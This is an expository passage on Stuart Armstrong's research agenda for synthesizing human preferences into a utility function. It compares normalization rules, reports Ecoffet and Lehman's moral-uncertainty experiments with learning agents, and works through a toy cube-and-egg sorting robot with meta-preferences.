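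Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which reports work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, shows what happens without normalization. Someone is 99% confident that we should maximize average happiness and 1% confident that we should maximize total happiness. In an otherwise empty universe, she can create one person with a happiness of 2 or a thousand people with a happiness of 1 each. Weighting the raw scores by her confidence gives 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 = 2 for the one person and 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1000 = 10.99 for the thousand, so she would create the thousand, even though she is 99% confident in the theory that favors the one person. If we first rescale each theory so that its worse option scores 0 and its better option scores 1, the one person scores 0.99 and the thousand score 0.01.

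### Rules for setting the scale

The usual rules divide each function Uᵢ by a number sᵢ that measures how much its scores vary, and then add the results using the weights pᵢ:

U(w) = Σ pᵢ × Uᵢ(w) / sᵢ

The rules differ in how they measure variation. Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets most of these measures as the losses a person would accept elsewhere in her life to change who makes a decision. In the table, μ is the function's average score over all the options.

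| Rule | Scale s | Price it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Highest score minus lowest score | Taking over the decision from an enemy who wants the exact opposite |
| Mean to max | Highest score minus μ | Taking over from somebody who chooses at random |
| Min to mean | μ minus lowest score | Replacing the enemy with somebody who chooses at random |
| Mean difference | Average gap between two randomly drawn options | Getting the better of the two options instead of the worse |
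| Standard deviation | Square root of the average of (U(w) − μ)² | None, because it squares the scores |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives every function the same variance, so people also call this rule variance normalization.

The choice of rule can decide which option wins. Suppose a person is choosing among four towns and cares equally about the landscape (X) and the company (Y). X scores the towns 1, 0, 0 and 10, and Y scores them 10, 9, 0 and 0. Only the first and fourth towns can win, since the first scores higher than the second and third on both X and Y.

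| Rule | Scale for X | Scale for Y | First town | Fourth town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 10 | **1.10** | 1.00 |
| Mean to max | 7.25 | 5.25 | **2.04** | 1.38 |
| Min to mean | 2.75 | 4.75 | 2.47 | **3.64** |
| Mean difference | 3.88 | 4.88 | 2.31 | **2.58** |
| Standard deviation | 4.21 | 4.76 | 2.34 | **2.38** |

X and Y have the same range, so dividing by range scales them equally. But X has only one high score and Y has two, so X has a smaller standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks X less than Y, which is enough to put the fourth town ahead.

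### The case for equal variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* that variance normalization is the best of these rules. Their standard is "equal say", which means that two theories should have the same influence on a person's decisions if she is equally confident in both.

They object to the range rule with the case of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scores run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. The absolutist theory classes nearly every action as either permitted or forbidden, so the range rule makes one lie as bad as ten billion lives of agony. Under this rule, Sophie should tell the truth even if her confidence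 in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%. Equal variance reduces the absolutist theory's influence, because a theory whose scores cluster at two extremes has a large standard deviation for its range.

They also give two mathematical arguments. In one, they note that a function scoring every option the same has no effect on a decision, so they measure a function's influence by its distance from the nearest flat function. For X, that flat function scores every town 2.75. If we treat the scores as coordinates, the straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation. Other definitions of distance lead to other rules. Using the largest single difference, for example, gives the range rule.

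The other argument uses the idea of voting power. If we add a tiny amount of confidence in one theory while knowing nothing about the rest, the chance that this changes the choice between two options is proportional to the gap between their scores. The benefit of changing the choice, by that theory's standard, is also proportional to the gap, so the expected benefit is proportional to its square. The average squared gap between two options is twice the variance, so theories have equal voting power when their variances are equal. If we equalize only the chance of changing the choice, we get the mean difference rule.

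These arguments make variance a reasonable default, but they rely on an idea of fairness that doesn't fit one person's preferences well. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that one can be unfair to people but not to theories. A woman's taste in music has no claim to equal treatment either. Giving her preferences equal say makes sense only if her weights already fully reflect how much each one matters to her.

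### Which options count

Every rule in the table depends on the list of options. Suppose the fourth town has two names, and somebody lists it under both. The standard deviation of X then rises to 4.75 and that of Y falls to 4.66, and this change alone makes the first town beat the fourth, by 2.35 to 2.11.

Duplicates don't affect the range rule, but it depends entirely on the highest and lowest scores. Suppose a fifth town scores 0 for landscape and −10 for company. She would never choose it, because the third town has the same landscape and better company. But including it doubles the range of Y, so the fourth town now wins by 1.0 to 0.6.

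No rule avoids this problem completely. Armstrong notes that adding an unwanted option can sometimes change a method's choice if the method never picks an option that every preference ranks below the same alternative and doesn't let a single preference dictate the result. This is a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting.

It helps to set the scales once, over all the situations a person might face, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend. Resetting them for each decision makes a trivial choice count as much as a serious one. It can also produce circular rankings, because with only two options every rule reduces to a weighted vote between the preferences, and such votes can be circular, as they were for the three jobs compared on pay, location and interest.

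Setting the scales once for all decisions requires knowing how the scores are distributed over all the options the person might ever face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight each possible decision by how likely she would have thought she was to face it, before she had any evidence about her life. They admit that this is hard to calculate and say they are defining the correct answer rather than a usable procedure, so an AI would still need a usable approximation.

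The scale also depends on how we count options. Armstrong treats each complete policy (a plan for every situation) as one option. Suppose a person chooses between good and bad food on half of all days and between good and bad music on the other half. The two preferences then have equal standard deviations. Now suppose that on music days the light from a distant star is equally often slightly redder or slightly bluer, and a policy can respond to this. The extra policies reduce the standard deviation of the music preference by 29%, which increases its influence by 41%, even though the person doesn't care about the star. Armstrong considers this a big worry about using variance. But the problem comes from counting policies, and it disappears if we instead calculate the variance within each situation and average the results, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer.

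### A hidden rule in the first toy model

In July 2019, Armstrong built a toy model that seems to need no normalization. It spaces the worlds that a preference ranks two points apart and centers them on zero. All other worlds score zero. If a person prefers worlds with more smiling people, and ranks ten worlds with zero to nine smiles, the scores run from −9 to 9. If she also prefers that a friend hear the truth, and that preference ranks only two worlds, they score −1 and 1.

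The equal spacing is itself a normalization rule, because it makes one step worth the same in every preference. The table shows the value of going from the worst world to the best under this rule and two alternatives, with the scale for truth held fixed.

| Rule | Smiles, worst to best | Truth, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 18 | 2 |
| Equal range | 2 | 2 |
| Equal variance over all worlds | 1.4 | 2 |

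If every step in a ranking is given the same size, the smiles count nine times as much as the truth, even if she cares equally about both. If she began to notice half-smiles, the smile ranking would have nineteen levels and would count eighteen times as much as the truth. If the preferences are instead scaled to have equal variance, the smiles count for less than the truth, because a preference that ranks more worlds has more nonzero scores, which raise its variance, so it is scaled down more.

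The right rule depends on the person. If every smile matters to her for its own sake, equal steps are sensible, but if she only wants the crowd to be cheerful, equal range is closer. The toy model contains no information about this, so its designer decides by choosing the spacing.

### When preferences overlap

Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date* (September 2019) proposes a method meant to avoid dependence on a list of options. The method uses a hypothetical lottery that picks one preference at random, according to the preferences' weights, and chooses the option that preference ranks highest. The scale for each function is its highest score minus its expected score under this lottery. Listing an option twice doesn't change the scale, and neither does adding one that no preference ranks highest.

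For the four towns, the lottery picks the first or the fourth with equal probability. The scales are 4.5 for X and 5 for Y, and both towns total 2.22. With two equally weighted preferences, each scale is half the gap between the two favorites, measured by that preference, so the favorites always tie, though a compromise can still beat them. In Armstrong's example, each of n preferences gives its own favorite a score of 1, a shared second choice ½ and everything else 0. The shared second choice wins whenever n is greater than two.

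The main flaw, as Armstrong points out, is that large weights count twice. Suppose two preferences have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The lottery usually picks the stronger one's favorite, so that preference is close to its highest score. Its scale is therefore small, which increases its influence, and its weight then increases it again. When the two favorites compete, the stronger preference has 81 times the influence of the weaker one instead of nine times. The same happens with ten equally weighted preferences if nine of them agree. Armstrong considered using the square roots of the weights, but this and the other obvious fixes made the result jump as preferences became more similar or a weight approached zero.

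The simpler rules can count one wish twice when preferences overlap, for example by recording "wants quiet evenings" and "dislikes noise at night" as separate preferences, each with full weight. Armstrong's agenda groups similar preferences before normalizing them, which should help, but the result then depends on how they are grouped.

### Tests with learning agents

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) tested two methods on software agents that learn by trial and error. The agents act in small grid worlds modeled on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone diverts it toward one. Ecoffet and Lehman scored actions by utilitarianism, which counts everyone harmed, and by deontology, which judges actions by rules and here counts only harm that the agent causes. They varied the confidence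 in each theory and the number of people in the trolley's path.

Adding raw scores gives arbitrary results. Scoring harm to the bystander as −1 or −10 represents the same deontological preference, because doing nothing scores 0 either way. But with equal confidence in both theories and three people in danger, the agent pulls the switch if the score is −1 and does nothing if it is −10.

The first method they tested, variance voting, divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, calculated from the average variance over the situations the agent encounters. With this method, the agent gave the same answer for −1 and −10 and pulled the switch more readily as more people were in danger. The other method, Nash voting, needs no common scale. It trains a separate program for each theory and gives every program the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions. The agent multiplies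 the votes by the confidence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total.

Nash voting handled compromise badly. In one version of the trolley problem, the agent could push a large man onto the tracks, divert the trolley toward two people, or do nothing.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert toward two people | −2 | −1 |
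| Do nothing, so the trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is a natural compromise when many people are in danger. Variance voting chose it when confidence in the two theories was similar. Under Nash voting, the agent almost never diverted the trolley, because each program learned to put all its votes on its theory's favorite action, so the theory the agent had more confidence in won. For the same reason, the number of people in danger didn't affect the choice under Nash voting in a single trolley problem. The number had some effect when the agent faced two problems in a row, because the programs learned to save votes for a second problem that might matter more.

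Variance voting failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never chose it, but its presence often changed the choice from pulling the switch to doing nothing. Nash voting was unaffected. In a simplified case with ten people in danger, equal confidence in both theories, and normalization within this single choice, the theories are exactly balanced without the doomsday action. With it, the utilitarian standard deviation rises to about 139 and the deontological one to 4.5, so deontology's push toward doing nothing is more than three times as strong as utilitarianism's push toward the switch. Deleting options that both theories reject would fix this case, but a third theory that favored doomsday would bring the option back, even if confidence in that theory were very low.

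Ecoffet and Lehman also found that the variance can depend on the agent's own behavior. They constructed an example in which choosing either action changes the variances so that the other becomes better, so learning never settles. An AI that rescaled a person's preferences based on the situations it expected to create could have the same problem.

Splitting a theory into variants can also change the result. Suppose confidence is 60% in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology, each theory's budget is proportional to its confidence, and a vote of size v uses up v² of the budget. Utilitarianism then gets 0.77 votes and deontology gets 0.63. If we divide deontology into two variants that agree about the case, with 20% confidence each, they get 0.89 votes together and win. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore gave every theory the same budget and multiplied its votes by its confidence afterward, which removes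 the problem when the variants agree.

They ran each experiment only once and wrote the theories' scores themselves. The results are good evidence of how the rules can fail, but they can't show which rule would match a real person's judgment.

### Population ethics within one person

Armstrong's *Synthesising divergent preferences* (January 2019) applies normalization to one person's conflicting views about how many people there should be and how well they should live. The person vaguely favors maximizing total happiness, values equality, and has a meta-preference for simple theories. She also remembers many examples of good and bad societies from history, novels and films.

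An AI predicts how she would respond to some standard arguments. One is the mere addition argument, which starts with a happy population, adds people whose lives are less good but still worth living, and then evens out everyone's happiness while raising the total. Each step looks harmless, but repeating the steps leads to the "repugnant conclusion" that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. She accepts the logic but recoils from the conclusion, which most of her examples contradict.

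Suppose, with invented numbers, that her weights are 3 for total happiness, 2 for equality, 4 for her examples and 1 for simplicity. The mere addition argument appeals to her wish for a simple theory, but it works only if one already cares about total happiness, which makes up three fifths of her theoretical views. Total happiness therefore gains 0.6 from the weight on simplicity. The AI also fits a function to her examples, which turns out to be mostly prioritarian, meaning that gains for the worst-off count for more. The result is

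U = 3.6 × total + 2 × equality + 4 × examples

Total happiness can vary by billions, so without a common scale it would outweigh the other preferences in the formula. Armstrong uses the range rule, which, for each preference, assigns 1 to the best outcome the person could bring about and 0 to the worst. He concedes that this rule has no particularly nice properties, but says the other rules don't either.

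Armstrong expects the sum to favor worlds that do well by all three standards over worlds that maximize one and do very badly by the others. A commenter objected that this depends on the shapes of the functions. If the preferences compete for resources and each one's score rises in proportion to what it receives, the highest total comes from giving everything to one of them. Armstrong agreed and suggested a soft minimum instead of a sum.

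Another commenter asked how much power we should assume the person has when we calculate the range. If she could take over the universe, the range for total happiness would be about eight billion times larger than if she controlled only one person's share of it, while the range for a preference with strongly diminishing returns might grow by a factor of only 2 or 100. Armstrong based the range on what she could realistically achieve, so two people with identical values but different abilities would get different utility functions. He replied that the range is supposed to measure how much depends on her choice, and that the effect is huge if she is about to program an AI. His agenda is meant for exactly that situation, so the scale for her everyday preferences would depend on the most extreme worlds a powerful AI could create, which she understands least.

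The result also depends on when we normalize. The same commenter, responding to Armstrong's September post, pointed out that we might normalize while unsure how many lives the universe can support and later find out. Suppose the range for total happiness is equally likely to be 1 or 999, so we divide by the average, 500. If the range turns out to be 1, total happiness will have almost no influence on her choices, and if it is 999, it will have about twice as much as we intended. Armstrong suggested a separate scale for each possible size, but then the theory that cares most about the number of people gets less weight per person in a larger universe. He accepted that any such rule gives different answers at different times, and proposed applying it once and keeping the result. The commenter thought people would almost certainly regret this, and preferred to keep their options open.

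### Asking the person

In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, Armstrong says that the ideal is to copy how people actually trade their preferences against each other rather than to decide this in advance. This is easy for the four towns. Moving from the fourth to the first gains 10 points of company and loses 9 points of landscape. If she says the two towns are equally good, then 9 divided by the landscape scale (X) equals 10 divided by the company scale (Y), so the scale for X is 0.9 times the scale for Y. If she prefers the first town, the ratio is higher, and if she prefers the fourth, it is lower. Her answer settles what the five rules disagreed about and requires no list of options.

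A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed a similar method that gives one extra dollar the same value under every theory. Armstrong objected that this depends only on a function's behavior near the present situation, so two nearly identical functions could get very different weights. The commenter then noticed a worse problem with preferences that have diminishing returns. Spending less on such a preference raises the value of its next dollar, so the rule reduces its weight and it receives even less, until it gets nothing. The commenter still thought the method was reasonable for learning a person's values, but not for moral uncertainty.

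Stated trade-offs also become less reliable in situations far from ordinary life. People's reactions to a disaster barely grow with the number of victims, and Armstrong thinks that setting the scales by how strongly people react to examples would build in this error. He wants the AI to imagine the person in such situations, smooth out the noise in her trade-offs, and let her meta-preferences limit the result. This seems better than any fixed rule where she has clear views, but the AI still needs a default where she has none.

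### Does the choice matter?

Armstrong hopes that reasonable variations of his method will all give acceptable results. Whether they do depends largely on the available options. The scales hardly matter when one option is a good compromise. For example, if we add a fifth town that scores 8 for both landscape and company, it wins by a wide margin under every rule discussed here, including the lottery.

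Without one, the rules lead to either the first town, which has wonderful company and almost no landscape, or the fourth, where the company scores zero. Neither is a disaster if only a pleasant view and some friends are at stake. But if Y stood for something she can't do without, such as her freedom, the choice between two reasonable statistical formulas would decide whether she kept it. Armstrong's agenda includes an outside check for disasters, which would have to catch this case.

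His hope is therefore reasonable for ordinary choices, because these often allow compromise and people can correct a bad scale by stating their trade-offs. It is weakest for the decisions of a very powerful AI, which could find worlds that score extremely high on one preference and very low on the others. The scales would then largely determine which world it chose.

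## A sorting robot with preferences about its preferences

In *Full toy model for preference learning* (October 2019), Armstrong applied most of his agenda to one small case, the robot discussed earlier that sorts red cubes and blue eggs and has trouble with purple objects. He wanted an example that people could work through by hand and criticize step by step.

The robot works in a room for a thousand time steps. Cubes and eggs arrive on a conveyor belt, which moves them one square to the right each step and eventually carries them out of the room for good. The robot can walk, pick up one object at a time and put it down on the floor, on the belt or in one of two bins, one for cubes and one for eggs.

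Armstrong imagines that sloppy training left the robot with a collection of overlapping comparisons instead of one clear goal. Each comparison concerns the position of a single object, with everything else held fixed. Rewording a question changes how strongly the robot prefers something but not what it prefers, so each comparison has an average weight and a standard deviation across wordings. The weights below are illustrative, but those involving the bins reproduce the main utilities in Armstrong's post.

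| Comparison | Weight for a cube | Weight for an egg |
|---|---|---|
| In the right bin rather than the wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| In the right bin rather than on the floor | 12 | 9 |
| On the floor rather than in the wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| On the floor rather than on the belt | 2 | None |
| On one belt square rather than the next one to the right (or out of the room) | 1 | 1 |

The robot cares less about eggs, so Armstrong subtracts 3 from each of the first four weights. This would make the weight for floor over belt −1, but a weight can't be negative, so he treats the egg version of that comparison as nonexistent.

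The robot also slightly prefers some floor tiles to others. Armstrong relies on machine learning to recognize that these differences are trivial and to group different phrasings of the same question. If somebody asks the robot to compare a cube in its bin with a cube on the belt, it answers by combining "bin over floor" with "floor over belt", so that answer doesn't count as a separate preference. All the weights are already in the same unit, so the robot doesn't need to find a common scale.

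### The first synthesis

The cube comparisons conflict. If the right bin is 12 better than the floor and the floor is 12 better than the wrong bin, the two bins should be 24 apart, but the robot puts them only 20 apart. Armstrong settles this with the least-squares rule from *Toy model piece #5*. Let the floor score 0. The two comparisons with the floor are equally strong, so the right bin scores x and the wrong bin scores −x. The rule then minimizes

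20 × (20 − 2x)² + 2 × 12 × (12 − x)²

and the minimum is at

x = (20² + 12²) / (2 × 20 + 12) = 544 / 52 ≈ 10.46

This lies between 10, which the comparison of the two bins implies, and 12, which the comparisons with the floor imply. It is closer to 10 because the comparison of the bins has a larger weight and because changing x by one point changes the gap between the bins by two points.

For an egg the same formula gives (17² + 9²) / (2 × 17 + 9), or about 8.60. Leaving the belt aside, the robot's utility function gives 10.46 points for each cube in the right bin and 8.60 for each egg, and subtracts the same amounts for objects in the wrong bin. If the robot has time to sort only one object, it chooses the cube. It values a certain egg as much as an 82% chance of a cube.

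### Why eggs on the belt score above the floor

The belt has four squares, and the robot thinks each step to the right is bad. For an egg, the last two rows of the table supply only that dislike of moving right, which fixes the gaps between the belt squares and the world outside but not how any of them compare with the floor. The egg's belt positions are therefore an unlinked group, and Armstrong's equal-average convention centers it on zero. Five outcomes spaced one point apart with an average of zero score as follows:

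| Where the egg is | Score |
|---|---|
| First belt square (far left) | 2 |
| Second | 1 |
| Third | 0 |
| Fourth | −1 |
| Carried out of the room | −2 |

So the robot would rather have an egg at the left end of the belt than on the floor, although nobody designed it to want that and it never expressed that preference. Armstrong says that common-sense scores would fall from left to right and never be positive. Cubes don't have this problem, because the preference "floor over belt" links the belt's scores to the floor's and puts the average belt square 2 points below the floor. In Armstrong's calculation, the robot loses 4.44 points if it lets a cube leave the room and 2 if it lets an egg leave.

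The oddity does little harm in this room. While the robot still has time, it can move an egg from the belt to the bin for 8.60 points, which is more than any belt square is worth. It also can't collect points by repeatedly carrying an egg back to the left end, because the egg loses whatever it gained as it moves right again. The positive scores matter only for eggs still on the belt when the thousand steps run out. A robot holding an egg with no time left to reach a bin would do better to set it down at the left end of the belt than on the floor.

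A weak version of the missing comparison wouldn't remove the oddity. Suppose the robot preferred the floor to the belt for eggs with a weight of 0.5. The rule would then put the average belt square half a point below the floor, but the leftmost square would still come out slightly above the floor. This happens partly because the rule uses a general statement such as "the floor is better than the belt" to set an average distance, whereas the speaker probably means that every floor tile is better than every belt square. A least-squares fit can't require every square to rank below the floor.

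A weight of zero also doesn't distinguish a robot that has considered the question and judged the floor and the belt equally good for eggs from one that has never thought about it. The weight sets both how much better one option is than the other and how much the comparison matters, so a considered judgment that two options are equal has no importance, and the procedure treats it as if the robot had never made it.

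### Two wishes about the weights

Armstrong next gives the robot two meta-preferences. The first, with weight 1, is that its preferences about cubes and eggs should mirror each other. The second, whose weight can be set to 2 here, is that only comparisons involving the bins should matter.

A meta-preference changes the weights of the preferences below it by up to its own weight. The bins-only wish can only lower weights, while the wish for symmetry lowers some and raises others. The procedure then repeats the least-squares fit with the new weights.

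The bins-only wish takes 2 points off each comparison that doesn't mention a bin. "Floor over belt" drops from 2 to 0, and the dislike of moving right drops from 1 to 0. This removes everything about the belt from the utility function, including the strange positive scores for eggs. The belt term could take 4.44 points off the robot's score for a single cube, but a wish of weight 2 is enough to delete it because the wish acts on the two small weights that produced the term. Most of the 4.44 came from the dislike of moving right, which applied again at each step along the belt.

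This makes the outcome depend on how the preferences are divided up. If one wish of weight 5 is recorded as five separate wishes of weight 1, a meta-preference that subtracts 2 from each weight deletes all five, whereas it would leave the single wish with a weight of 3. A meta-preference that multiplied weights, for example by halving them, would have the same effect on both records and would never delete a wish. Armstrong's agenda mentions only raising and lowering weights, which allows either method, but the robot's belt term survives under multiplication and disappears under subtraction.

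The deletion also removes something sensible. The robot no longer minds a cube leaving the room, except for the lost chance to bin it. If the robot was too busy to bin every cube, the old utility function gave it a reason to lift a cube onto the floor before the belt carried it off. The new one does so only if the robot expects to come back for that cube.

A weaker wish to ignore the belt would have done worse. With a weight of 1, it would delete the dislike of moving right but leave "floor over belt" with a weight of 1. All the belt squares would then score −1 for a cube, while nothing would link a cube outside the room to any other outcome. By the equal-average convention, a cube outside the room would get the average score of all the linked positions, which is higher than −1. The robot would therefore prefer a cube leaving the room to one sitting on the belt, an absurdity that neither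 ignoring the belt completely nor respecting it fully would have produced.

### Why the symmetry is only partial

The wish to treat cubes and eggs alike moves each weight 1 point toward its counterpart.

| Comparison | Cube | Egg |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 → 19 | 17 → 18 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 → 11 | 9 → 10 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 → 11 | 9 → 10 |

The weights started 3 points apart and end 1 point apart. Because both weights move, a meta-preference with a weight of 1.5 would have made them equal. Repeating the fit gives (19² + 11²) / (2 × 19 + 11), or 9.84, for a cube and (18² + 10²) / (2 × 18 + 10), or 9.22, for an egg, so the difference between them has shrunk by two thirds.

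This follows the agenda's principle that a meta-preference has only as much force as the person gives it. If the robot can save either one cube or one egg for certain, it still takes the cube every time. The wish for symmetry affects only closer trade-offs, where a sure egg is now worth a 94% chance of a cube, up from 82%. This would poorly represent the view of someone who thinks a trait such as color should have no influence on how she treats others. She might hold that principle with moderate strength and still mean that color should have no influence at all, but a procedure that uses strength only to set how far her preferences shift can't distinguish her from a person who wants slightly less bias.

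It's unclear whether the same wish could have repaired the eggs' belt scores. Mirroring cubes and eggs would give the robot a preference against eggs being on the belt, but it has no such comparison, and a rule that changes the weights of existing preferences may not be able to create one. The question doesn't arise in Armstrong's example because the bins-only wish deletes the belt comparisons anyway.

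### Discounting inconsistent answers, and who sets the default

So far the procedure has used the average weights and ignored how much the robot's answers vary. The robot's third meta-preference is that the procedure should reduce each weight by its standard deviation before combining anything. Armstrong had already counted variation in answers as evidence in *One-step hypothetical preferences*.

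Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for the comparison of the two bins and 2 for each comparison with the floor. The cube's weights fall from 19, 11 and 11 to 18, 9 and 9, and the egg's from 18, 10 and 10 to 17, 8 and 8. The fit now gives 9 points for a cube and 8.40 for an egg.

However, this wish is about the method of synthesis, not any particular preference, and Armstrong doesn't let it fully determine the result. The final utility function mixes the standard method's results, 9.84 and 9.22, with those of the method the robot prefers, 9 and 8.40, in proportion to the methods' weights. The robot's wish has a weight like any other meta-preference. The designers have to choose the standard method's weight, because the robot has no opinion about it.

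With equal weights, a cube scores 9.42 and an egg 8.81. That hardly affects what the robot does, because the discount shrinks both scores by similar proportions, and an egg scores between 93% and 94% as much as a cube whatever the mixture. The default's weight matters much more if the robot is consistent about one kind of object and erratic about the other. Suppose its answers about eggs never vary, while those about cubes have a standard deviation of 6. Discounting lowers the cube's weights to 13, 5 and 5 and its score to 6.26, but the egg stays at 9.22. If the robot's wish has a weight of 1 and the default a weight of 6, a cube scores 9.33 and the robot still saves cubes first. If the default's weight is 4, a cube scores 9.12 and the robot saves eggs first.

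Armstrong notes that ordinary meta-preferences don't raise this issue, since only their weights relative to one another and to the preferences below them matter. Doubling every number the robot reports, including the strength of its wish for symmetry, doubles its utilities but doesn't change its choices. The designers set the default's weight, so it wouldn't double. A person who describes all her feelings in larger numbers would therefore have more influence over the method than a reserved person with the same values, unless somebody first found a common unit for her weights and the designers' weight.

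The discount also assumes that inconsistency means a preference is weak. It can equally mean that the preference depends on something the question left out, as when someone prefers apples one day and oranges the next. Subtracting the standard deviation would then weaken two strong preferences because the procedure treated them as one uncertain preference.

### Two robots and the smoothed minimum

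Armstrong then adds another robot that sorts in the same room. If asked in advance, the first robot cares equally about objects it sorts and objects the other robot sorts, so its utility is the sum of their two scores. But if asked in the middle of the work, it cares mainly about raising its own score while it is behind the other robot, and once it has caught up, it doesn't mind who sorts the next object. This is an identity preference, a preference about what kind of sorter it is.

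Let a be the robot's own score and b the other robot's. One function that behaves this way is the smaller of 2a and a + b. When a is less than b, the function equals 2a, so only the robot's own sorting can increase it. When a is greater than b, it equals a + b, so sorting by either robot increases it equally.

The robot's answers aren't likely to switch so abruptly at the moment of catching up, so Armstrong replaces the strict minimum with a smoothed one. A standard formula for the smoothed minimum of two quantities A and B is

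S = −(1/k) × ln(e^(−kA) + e^(−kB))

where a larger k gives a sharper switch. With A = 2a, B = a + b and k = 0.1, small gains are worth the following amounts, per point:

| Own score | Other robot's score | Strict: own gain | Strict: other's gain | Smoothed: own gain | Smoothed: other's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 1.88 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.88 |

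The robot never stops caring about its colleague's work, and never becomes indifferent about who does it. Armstrong points out that this is the same type of object as the robot's other preferences, but harder to define because the scores no longer simply add up. The weight of "I should be the one to bin this cube" now changes during the day, depending on how far ahead or behind the robot is.

The robot now has two incompatible accounts of its values, the sum it gives in advance and the smoothed minimum it gives while working. Without a relevant meta-preference, a default has to decide which counts. Armstrong considers a robot with a strong meta-preference for following the views it will hold later. The robot expects to still favor the sum, because it doesn't foresee becoming competitive. The procedure can predict the robot's later views better than the robot can, so it chooses the smoothed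 minimum. The synthesis thus corrects a factual mistake while respecting the robot's wish, much as it would steer a person away from a date she wrongly expects to enjoy.

A robot could just as easily have the opposite meta-preference, seeing competitiveness as something that overcomes it on the job and wanting its calm judgment from before the work to decide. The smoker has the same choice between what she wants at the coffee break and what she wants the evening before. The correction works only because the robot has already said whether its preferences before or during the work should decide. It also relies on the procedure's forecast of feelings that the robot doesn't yet have and would deny, and the robot can't check that forecast at the time of synthesis.

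### Strange objects and a button

Late in the example, things that look nothing like cubes or eggs begin to arrive on the belt. Some change shape, some are alive, and some float or glow. Pressing a button stops them from arriving but doesn't bring any more cubes or eggs.

The robot has a reason to press the button only if it still has its belt preferences. If the bins-only wish has deleted them, it can ignore the strange objects without losing points. If they remain, the robot could lose points when an object that might count as a cube leaves the room, and could lose more by putting it in the wrong bin. Armstrong lets an object count as partly a cube and partly an egg, and the two shares needn't add up to one, so a cube glued to an egg could count fully as both. The robot would then lose 4.44 + 2 = 6.44 points if the object left the room. That is the most it would give up to avoid the object,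 provided it is cautious enough to weigh possible losses above possible gains.

The agenda has to add a penalty to make an AI avoid ambiguous situations. The robot gets a reason to avoid them without such a penalty, from its existing dislike of objects leaving the room, but loses that reason because of a wish unrelated to strange objects. Someone who simplifies her values by dropping a minor preference could likewise lose her only motive for caution in cases she has never imagined.

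### Asking which preference is reasonable

The least-squares rule resolves the conflict between 20 and 24 without asking the robot about it. The agenda left such reflection to meta-preferences about the synthesis, where being rational was one of many ways to settle a contradiction. Elsewhere in his series of toy models, Armstrong suggested making this reflection an explicit step. The procedure would explain the contradiction to the person in a brief hypothetical question, and she would give a verdict.

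Her verdict may depend on how the question is worded, especially if it grows into a conversation with further arguments and evidence. Armstrong therefore looks at the spread of verdicts she would give under different conditions. If she usually reaches the same verdict after hearing most of the relevant evidence, that verdict has a strong claim to be her rational resolution. If small changes in the order of the evidence or the time she has to think would reverse her verdict, her preference is much weaker. He expects people like himself to agree about whether the expected number of lives saved should dominate most other considerations in medicine, and to disagree wildly about population ethics.

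The same kind of question can test whether a factor should count at all. Many people have racial or other biases that they think should not affect their decisions. People can consider only a few possibilities at a time, so Armstrong thinks it is better to ask whether particular factors should be relevant than whether the factors on a given list are the only relevant ones.

The robot's bins-only wish is badly formed by that standard. It amounts to a claim that one list of considerations is complete, and it makes the robot lose its dislike of cubes leaving the room. If asked whether a cube leaving the room should matter, the robot might well have said yes. This lends some support to the worry in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* that it is unsafe for a machine to carry out people's remarks about how to handle their own values.

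The explicit step also wouldn't catch the strange scores for eggs, because it starts from a contradiction, and the robot's egg comparisons don't involve the belt, so they can't contradict each other about it. A procedure would also have to look for results the person never endorsed, such as an egg on the belt scoring higher than an egg on the floor, and ask the person about them.

Armstrong lets the verdicts override a person's other preferences only to the extent that she puts weight on her own rationality. People often keep a view even when they can't find the flaw in an argument against it, and he thinks we wouldn't want them always to give in, particularly if they have little skill or practice in reasoning. Limiting the verdicts this way protects people from clever arguments, but it also means that someone who cares little about consistency could see her contradiction clearly, resolve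 it one way, and get a utility function that mostly resolves it the other way.

### What the example takes for granted

Armstrong wanted to begin with a real machine learning agent that used several overlapping, slightly contradictory models. He couldn't find one transparent enough, so he invented the robot and hoped that a later version would replace it. The description gives the robot's weights, so nobody had to extract them. "Bin", "floor" and "cube" already refer to the right things, at least until the purple objects arrive. Armstrong is frankest about the machine learning step, where he added noise and trivial differences himself and then assumed that an algorithm would correctly recognize them as such.

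The example is good evidence that the later steps can be carried out, and it exposed faults in them, including the belt scores. But it is no evidence that a procedure could get such a clean table of comparisons from a person or a trained network, and critics of the agenda expected most of the difficulty there.

One reader called the format a nice illustration of a very abstract algorithm and wished more people would illustrate their algorithms this way. Another found it really handy but thought that a model of a human needs exactly one more layer between the data and the values. With too many layers, the model predicts the world well but has no part that anyone could identify as the person's desires. With too few, it has to force human behavior into a shape that doesn't fit. This reader gave the example of a model built on survey answers. People make systematic errors in these answers and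 may not know it. For example, they have trouble using one scale consistently for values that differ by several orders of magnitude. The reader wanted the model to learn about these errors from other kinds of data.

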